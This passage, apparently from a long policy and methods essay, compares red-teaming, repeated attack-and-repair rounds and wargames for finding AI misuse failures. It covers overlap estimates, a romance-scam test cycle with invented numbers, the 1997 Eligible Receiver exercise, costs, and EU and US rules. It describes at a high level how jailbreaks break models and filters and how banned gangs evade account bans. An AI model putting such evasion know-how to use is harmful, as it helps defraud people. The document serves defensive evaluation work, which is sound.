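The SWIFT and HFMEA groups contained different people, which probably explains some of the gap between their findings. Potts and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which two groups applied the same method to the same process and still identified only a few of the same risks. A comparison of one red team with one wargame would have the same problem, and organisers could avoid it only by having several teams use each method.

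Both groups also largely missed the risks that arose when patients moved between services, for example between the clinic and their family doctor, because the task map covered only work that the clinic controlled. Reviews of past incidents and interviews with staff indicated that these were the most serious risks. The HFMEA group did discuss whether patients understood their treatment, but set the subject aside because it didn't fit the procedure.

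An AI developer could easily make the same mistake. If it gives its red team and its wargame designers a diagram of its own product, both may overlook the bank that receives a fraud warning too late. Using a second method would not help much, because both methods would rely on the same diagram, which omits the bank.

The clinic had no adversary, so the percentages don't carry over to AI misuse. Few fields offer more comparisons between methods. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* covered 62 studies, of which 49 used a single method and 12 used two.

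### Estimating what both methods missed

Evaluators can also use the overlap between the two lists to estimate how many failures neither method found. Zoologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of failures on the two lists, and m the number that appear on both. The estimated total is

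N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose a red team finds 20 failures, a wargame finds 30, and six are on both lists. The wargame found six of the red team's 20, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the failures there are, the total is 100. The two lists together contain 44 different failures (20 + 30 − 6), so both methods would have missed the other 56.

The simple formula tends to overestimate when the numbers are small, so statisticians often use Douglas Chapman's correction, which adds one to each number and subtracts one from the result. It gives 92 in this example. Potts and colleagues applied Chapman's version to the clinic, counting each partial match as half a match, and estimated that there were 190 risks in total. The workshops had found about 110 of these between them.

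The estimate of 190 depends heavily on what counts as a match. It falls to about 150 if partial matches count in full and rises to about 260 if they don't count at all. Matching a red team's list against a wargame's would be harder still, because "the filter accepts requests written as fiction" and "the gang regains access within a day" might describe the same weakness or two unrelated ones.

The formula also assumes that a failure found by one method is no more or less likely to be found by the other. This is a poor assumption when the methods tend to find different kinds of failure. Suppose a deployment has 60 failures, 30 in the model and 30 in the institutions around it. The red team finds 20 failures, all in the model. The wargame finds 27 institutional failures and three in the model. If the red team also found two of those three, the same proportion as for all model failures, the formula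 gives 20 × 30 / 2, or 300 failures, five times the true number. The two methods together found 48 failures, so the estimate implies that 252 remain undiscovered, when only 12 do.

The estimate is instead too low when both methods overlook the same area. Suppose there are 200 failures, but only 50 lie within the diagram that both teams received. If the red team finds 20 of those 50 and the wargame finds 30, they should have about 12 in common, which makes 38 distinct failures. The estimated total is then 50, so 12 failures seem to be missing, when 162 are. In the clinic, the risks between services were likewise outside the map, so comparing the two lists could not have revealed them.

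Using the same staff for both methods can cause the same underestimate, because people tend to think of the same failures twice. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of 15 people who red-team generative AI, found that the same individuals or units often did both the attacking and the defending. Few of them used research on real users to decide which harms to look for. If such a group also designed the developer's wargame, a large overlap between the lists might reflect the group's habits more than how well it searched.

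It would be more cautious to estimate each level separately, and only where both methods had a fair chance of finding something. Many levels would then have no estimate. The Carnegie Mellon exercise can't be used to make one either, because it reports how many of Red's attacks Blue had anticipated but not how many attacks Blue anticipated in total.

### Measured, argued and unknown

In the table below, "measured" means that someone has used the method to test an AI system and found this kind of failure. "Argued" means that the conclusion rests on the method's design, on players' or umpires' judgements, or on evidence about another subject. "Unknown" means that the method's design may allow people to find the failure, but there is too little evidence to say whether they do.

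All the measured results come from attacks on working systems. Red teams have repeatedly broken models and the filters around them. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) reports the same gap between fixed tests and adaptive attackers that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found. The best evidence on methods that change after a repair is the experiment by Huang and colleagues, in which a filter and its attacker took turns.

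*ACEA* (2026) extends this kind of test with a platform on which any attacking program can compete against any defending program over the same language model. It should help developers learn how a particular defence fares against a particular attacker, but attackers can't switch to a different model. *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution* (2026) goes further and proposes letting whole populations of attackers and defenders adapt to each other over many rounds, a technique researchers had used to optimise strategies in simulated wargames. It is a position paper, so for now the proposal is only an argument.

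Wargames have no measured cells, but this doesn't mean they find fewer failures. Officials in the RAND Europe exercises discovered that they had no agreed threshold for an emergency, which they would not have learned from red-teaming a model. That finding relies on the players' own account and hasn't been checked against a real crisis. The changes of target in the CSIS game occurred in a simulated attack on infrastructure, and Green's accurate role-players forecast disputes unrelated to AI. No published game on AI misuse let a live attacker change providers, so that cell remains unknown, although wargaming seems well suited to the question.

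Some of the "misses" in the red-team columns result from the red teams' narrow scope. A red team with the wider remit that Majumdar and colleagues favour might find failures that the table assigns to wargames.

| What goes wrong, or how the attacker adapts | Single-run red-teaming | Attack-and-repair rounds | Wargame with a responding adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Level of failure** | | | |
| The model gives forbidden help | Finds it (measured) | Finds it (argued) | Misses it (argued) |
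| A filter around the model fails | Finds it (measured) | Finds it (measured) | Misses it (argued) |
| Account monitoring or access limits fail | Finds it if testers use ordinary accounts (argued) | Unknown | Finds it (argued) |
| Institutions respond late or badly | Misses it (argued) | Misses it (argued) | Finds it (argued) |
| **Kind of adaptation** | | | |
| Revised attempt against the same safeguard | Finds it (measured) | Finds it (measured) | Misses whether it works (argued) |
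| New method after the safeguard changes | Misses it (argued) | Finds it (measured) | Finds it (argued) |
| Move to another account or provider | Misses it (argued) | Misses it (argued) | Unknown |
| New target or goal | Misses it (argued) | Misses it (argued) | Finds it (argued) |

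## Using the two methods together

Many of the wargame findings in the table above rest on argument because nobody has tried the moves on a working system. A red team could try some of them. For example, it could find out whether a banned gang can open new accounts, but not whether a bank would ignore a warning. Combining the methods largely means picking out the claims a red team can test and putting its results back into the game.

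*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) offers a useful way to sort these claims by dividing the study of misuse into plausibility, performance and observed use. A model passes the plausibility stage for romance scams if it can write one convincing love letter, which a red team can check. Performance concerns how well and how cheaply the model writes such letters, and whether they are better than what a scam gang could produce without it. Measuring this usually takes experiments. Observed use is whether gangs actually use models to write the letters, which investigators learn from account monitoring, journalism and incident databases.

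The framework covers the likelihood of misuse but not safeguards, so it doesn't address what attackers do after a safeguard blocks one route. Its table of common methods also omits wargames. They would fit best between performance and observed use, as a way to guess what attackers will do before anyone can observe it.

*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury et al., 2025) proposes a similar loop for studying AI's effects on society. Research on the setting in which people will use a system guides red teams' search for failures, and field tests then show how far those failures occur in regular use. This is a position paper, and it does not focus on criminals. Nobody appears to have published a complete cycle of games and red-team tests for AI misuse, so the sequence below is a proposal.

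### A cycle for one release

Suppose a developer plans to release a chatbot in three months and is worried about romance scams. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Step | Input | Output | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the attackers | Threat reports, ban records and expert advice | A few actors with goals, budgets and known routes | The developer's investigators |
| Play the game | Those actors and a description of the safeguards | Possible adaptations and failures to respond | Fraud specialists as the gang; staff from the developer and a bank as themselves |
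| Sort the claims | The game's records | Precise claims to test, and a separate list of judgements | The umpire and the head of the red team |
| Test the claims | Each claim and a fixed version of the system | Success rates and estimates of effort | Red-teamers who did not play |
| Replay the game | The measured rates | Revised moves and outcomes | The original players, then new ones |
| Change the safeguards | Results from the tests and the replay | A new version and written predictions | The managers responsible for the release |

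The first step can go wrong if the developer relies only on threat reports, because a game that leaves out uncaught attackers will probably make the developer's monitoring look better than it is. Goldstein and Sastry suggest looking beyond past incidents, for instance by asking experts and reviewing lists of known risks. The developer should also include at least one gang that could never appear in its records, such as one that already uses an open-weight model.

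In the game, the developer bans the gang, which opens five new accounts. The umpire guesses that each has a 70% chance of surviving for a week. The gang then writes its own messages and asks the chatbot only to translate them. The developer's staff eventually link the accounts, but nobody knows whom to call at the bank. The developer now has two examples of how a gang might adapt and one of how its own response might fail. All three could be products of the game, since the umpire guessed the 70% and the fraud specialists playing the gang may be better organised than a real one.

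Sorting the claims takes care. "The gang gets back in" is too vague to test, but a red team can test whether an account opened with a new phone number stays open for seven days while sending scam messages, provided the messages go only to other testers. The missing contact at the bank needs a phone call rather than a red-team test. Whether the gang would prefer an open-weight model remains a judgement and should be recorded as one, because people tend to forget the claims without numbers once the others have them. The players in the Carnegie Mellon drone exercise got as far as this step when they decided that only practical testing could settle whether the adversarial patch would work.

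The red team opens 200 accounts without telling the staff who police them, and 46 are still open at the end of the week. That is 23%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 29%. A low rate may mean only that the testers weren't very good. Goldstein and Sastry describe a related problem in testing models, which they call the capability elicitation problem. A model that fails at a task might succeed with a better prompt, an extra tool or another try. They suggest a safety margin, where testers treat a task as plausible if the model comes close. The red team could do something similar by reporting its best tester's rate alongside the average.

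The measured rate then replaces the umpire's guess. If accounts survive independently of one another, the chance that at least one of five survives is 99.8% at the umpire's survival rate of 70% and 73% at the measured rate of 23%. The measured rate is two-thirds lower than the umpire's, but it lowers the gang's chance of returning by only about a quarter, and with ten accounts that chance rises to 93%. Independence is a strong assumption, because if the accounts share habits that let the developer find all of them at once, opening more will help the gang much less.

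Suppose the developer now adds an identity check, and a new test finds that only 4% of accounts survive. Ten accounts would give the gang a 34% chance of returning, and in the replay the person playing the gang gives up on the accounts and downloads an open-weight model. The red team has measured how well the new check works, but the move to another model is still one player's decision. Before the release, the managers should write down which move they expect from banned gangs and how soon. Investigators can then compare the prediction with what happens, although they may be unable to observe a gang that has switched to a downloaded model.

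The old 23% no longer applies once the identity check is in place, but some developers will be tempted to keep using it because another test takes time. They may also run the second round after they have fixed the release date, when its results can change very little. Developers can reasonably stop when another round would be unlikely to change what they release.

### Eligible Receiver 97

The US military put a live red team inside a wider scenario in June 1997. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, a declassified briefing, calls it the first large exercise to test how the Department of Defense would respond to an attack on its information infrastructure. The first phase simulated attacks that hit power systems and overloaded emergency phone lines in several cities. Its designers drew on an assessment of real weaknesses. In the second phase, the red team broke into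 real military computers using commonly available hacking tools. It changed and removed data, interrupted email and disrupted phone service.

According to Security Magazine's *Four Days in June*, the attack on the cities was a tabletop game that supplied some of the events for the live exercise. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) describes a third phase that declassified documents had only recently revealed. It included the hijacking of a ship at sea, with people playing North Korean special forces, and a hostage crisis at a satellite-tracking site. The National Security Agency (NSA) red team represented North Korea, Iran and Cuba, which wanted to force the United States to change its policies towards them.

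At the technical level, the exercise found serious vulnerabilities, poor security practices and little ability to detect an attack. At the institutional level, national decision-making was too slow to keep up with the attacks. The Department of Defense had no structure to coordinate its own defence and no way to work with the rest of the government, allies or private companies. Officials also faced unresolved legal questions, including whether an ambiguous intrusion was a matter for the police or the military.

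The department already had red-team results from 1995, when it attacked its own systems 38,000 times, as the director of central intelligence, George Tenet, testified in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Cyber Attack* (1998). The attacks succeeded 65% of the time, and 63% went completely undetected. Officials could therefore have known two years before the exercise that intruders could get in unnoticed, but they could not have learned from these rates that nobody was in charge of the response. Martelle says the exercise led to the military's first joint cyber command, in December 1998, but a real attack came in between, so it is hard to say how much credit the exercise deserves.

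That attack, Solar Sunrise, came in February 1998, when intruders used a well-known flaw to enter military networks. Few wargames are tested by a real attack within a year. According to the Joint Chiefs' briefing, the incident confirmed the exercise's findings on warning, detection, attribution, legal problems and organisation, although the military was judging its own exercise. The scenario was much less accurate about the attackers. It had three hostile states, whereas the FBI traced Solar Sunrise to two 16-year-olds in California. The weaknesses in the response seem to have depended little on who attacked.

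The red team probably understated what a serious enemy could do. Its members had to obey American law and used public tools, as the NSA's director told the senators. Keith Abernethy, a member of the team, said it had done only about 30% of what it could have. But the defenders had no notice of the exercise, so they may have looked worse than they would in a crisis with some warning. The NSA director's written statement, *Vulnerabilities of the National Information Infrastructure* (Minihan, 1998), concludes that fewer than thirty people with little money could do considerable damage to poorly protected systems.

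Slides in the Department of Defense's *Eligible Receiver 97-1* show that the NSA had already given 80% of its list of vulnerabilities to the agency that ran the defence networks, and that the military planned to test its fixes in further exercises. This plan resembles the cycle above, but the slides don't show whether the military carried it out or whether the fixes worked.

The public record has other weaknesses. Most of those slides are blacked out, and the briefing doesn't give the number of attempts, so readers can't calculate a success rate. Much of the vivid detail comes from red-team members who have campaigned for the documents' release. Sources differ even on basic facts, with Security Magazine counting eight cities and the briefing's map labelling nine places. More importantly, Martelle writes that the red team showed it could compromise civilian infrastructure networks, but according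 to the briefing, the attack on the power grid was simulated. The finding about the grid is therefore a well-informed assumption rather than a test result like the finding about military computers.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026) propose in *AI Integrity* that the US government organise something similar for AI developers. Intelligence agencies would attack the developers' infrastructure, and private security firms would try to poison their models. The proposal covers tampering with models rather than misuse, but its division of labour could suit a misuse exercise, because a government can bring together rival developers and banks when no single company could.

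### Staff, time and secrecy

The effort needed to prepare an exercise depends mostly on whether its attacks have to work. Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026) report in *AEGIS* that writing two attack paths for CIDeX 2025, a three-day cyber-defence exercise, took expert red-teamers up to 30 person-months. An attack path is a chain of steps from a first break-in to a final target. The experts had to find exploitable flaws in a network of 46 machines and link them into a believable story. A game in which players only say what they would do avoids nearly all of this work.

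The table compares this figure with others from earlier sections, using 160 hours per person-month. It gives only a rough idea of scale because each figure covers a different part of the work.

| Work | Reported cost | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's jailbreak of the better-defended system | Over 7 hours | One expert's search |
| OpenAI's automated testing of Astra | 200,000 hours on one A100 chip | Running Astra in one part of the tests |
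| RAND's games on AGI | At least 20 person-hours | Ten players for two hours |
| RAND's study of biological-attack planning | Up to 2,880 person-hours | The 12 main teams' work |
| CIDeX 2025 | Up to 4,800 person-hours | Writing two attack paths |

The CIDeX figure may soon be out of date. Tung and colleagues built an AI system that they say cuts the work from months to days, and participants in the exercise rated its attack paths about as highly as those written by people. The researchers were assessing their own tool, though, and the ratings covered the training experience, so the ratings don't show that either set of paths resembles what real attackers would do.

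Secrecy creates problems for both methods. Outside red-teamers often have to sign non-disclosure agreements, and Goldstein and Sastry worry that these could deter them from speaking publicly about a dangerous model. A game can spread sensitive information further, since its players may include a bank and a rival developer. The combined procedure reduces that risk a little. Players need to know that 23% of new accounts survive, but not how the red team kept them open, so the developer can withhold the technique.

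### Choosing on a limited budget

A developer that can afford only one method has good reasons to choose red-teaming. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists and gives engineers something to fix and retest, whereas a wargame might lead them to work on a problem that its umpire invented. Developers can red-team a model before release and, according to Goldstein and Sastry, can do it more quickly than research on performance.

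However, spending more on the same kind of attempts eventually adds little. The developer in the example would not have learned from another thousand prompts that nobody had a contact at the bank. In 1995 the Department of Defense had technical evidence from 38,000 attacks, but it still needed an exercise to discover how badly it was organised. A game can also save money on red-teaming by showing which routes are worth testing. A two-hour discussion with ten people takes about half a person-week of playing time, and even with several weeks of preparation it would cost far less than a live exercise like CIDeX.

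The best choice probably depends on the kind of misuse. When attackers can't easily get the same help with biological weapons from another model, a developer should pay for thorough red-teaming first and add a game if money remains. For fraud, it makes more sense to hold a small game first and use its results to choose the red team's targets, because scammers have many substitutes and depend on banks and platforms. Few developers need to build anything on the scale of Eligible Receiver. No study has measured how much harm either method prevents per dollar, so this advice rests on the reasons above rather than a comparison of results.

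### What current rules and guidance ask for

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to include adversarial testing in their model evaluations. CSET summarises the article's four duties as evaluating the models, assessing and mitigating systemic risks (roughly, large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause), reporting serious incidents, and keeping the models secure.

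The EU's code of practice explains how to meet these duties. Developers can follow the code or show compliance in another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The rules took effect for new models on 2 August 2025, and enforcement begins a year later.

Developers who sign the code also commit to developing scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, according to the text reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. They must then analyse the risk with model evaluations, risk modelling and information from outside the model. A written scenario seems to satisfy the scenario commitment, since the wording doesn't require anyone to play the attacker. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) also recognises the importance of continuously assessing whether safeguards work. Repeated rounds of attack and repair fit this aim, although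 a developer might argue that rerunning old attacks is enough.

A developer must report a serious incident, but neither Article 55's four duties nor the commitment on scenarios requires it to rehearse its response to one. Without a rehearsal, a company with an excellent reporting procedure could discover during an emergency that the person on duty has no authority to use it.

In the United States, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is voluntary draft guidance, so it doesn't oblige developers to write scenarios, test their models or hold exercises. NIST says it covers how to identify, measure and mitigate misuse risks throughout a model's life, and includes a new appendix on ways to evaluate models. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) praises NIST for treating a model's life as an iterative process, which would suit repeated tests.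 The consultation closed in March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists no final version.

Developers' own safety frameworks could fill the gap. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a template for frameworks that comply with the EU code. It includes open-ended testing to discover unexpected behaviour and a section on readiness for serious incidents. A company could naturally commit to an exercise in the readiness section, but it could also list only contact details there. The template doesn't show what any developer adopted in 2026. OpenAI's 2026 documents on Astra contain detailed threat models and extensive adversarial testing, but they describe work done for one release and don't set requirements for the next.

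A legal duty to hold response exercises would also need to cover more than AI developers. The EU's safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, so it can't require a bank or a police force to take part.
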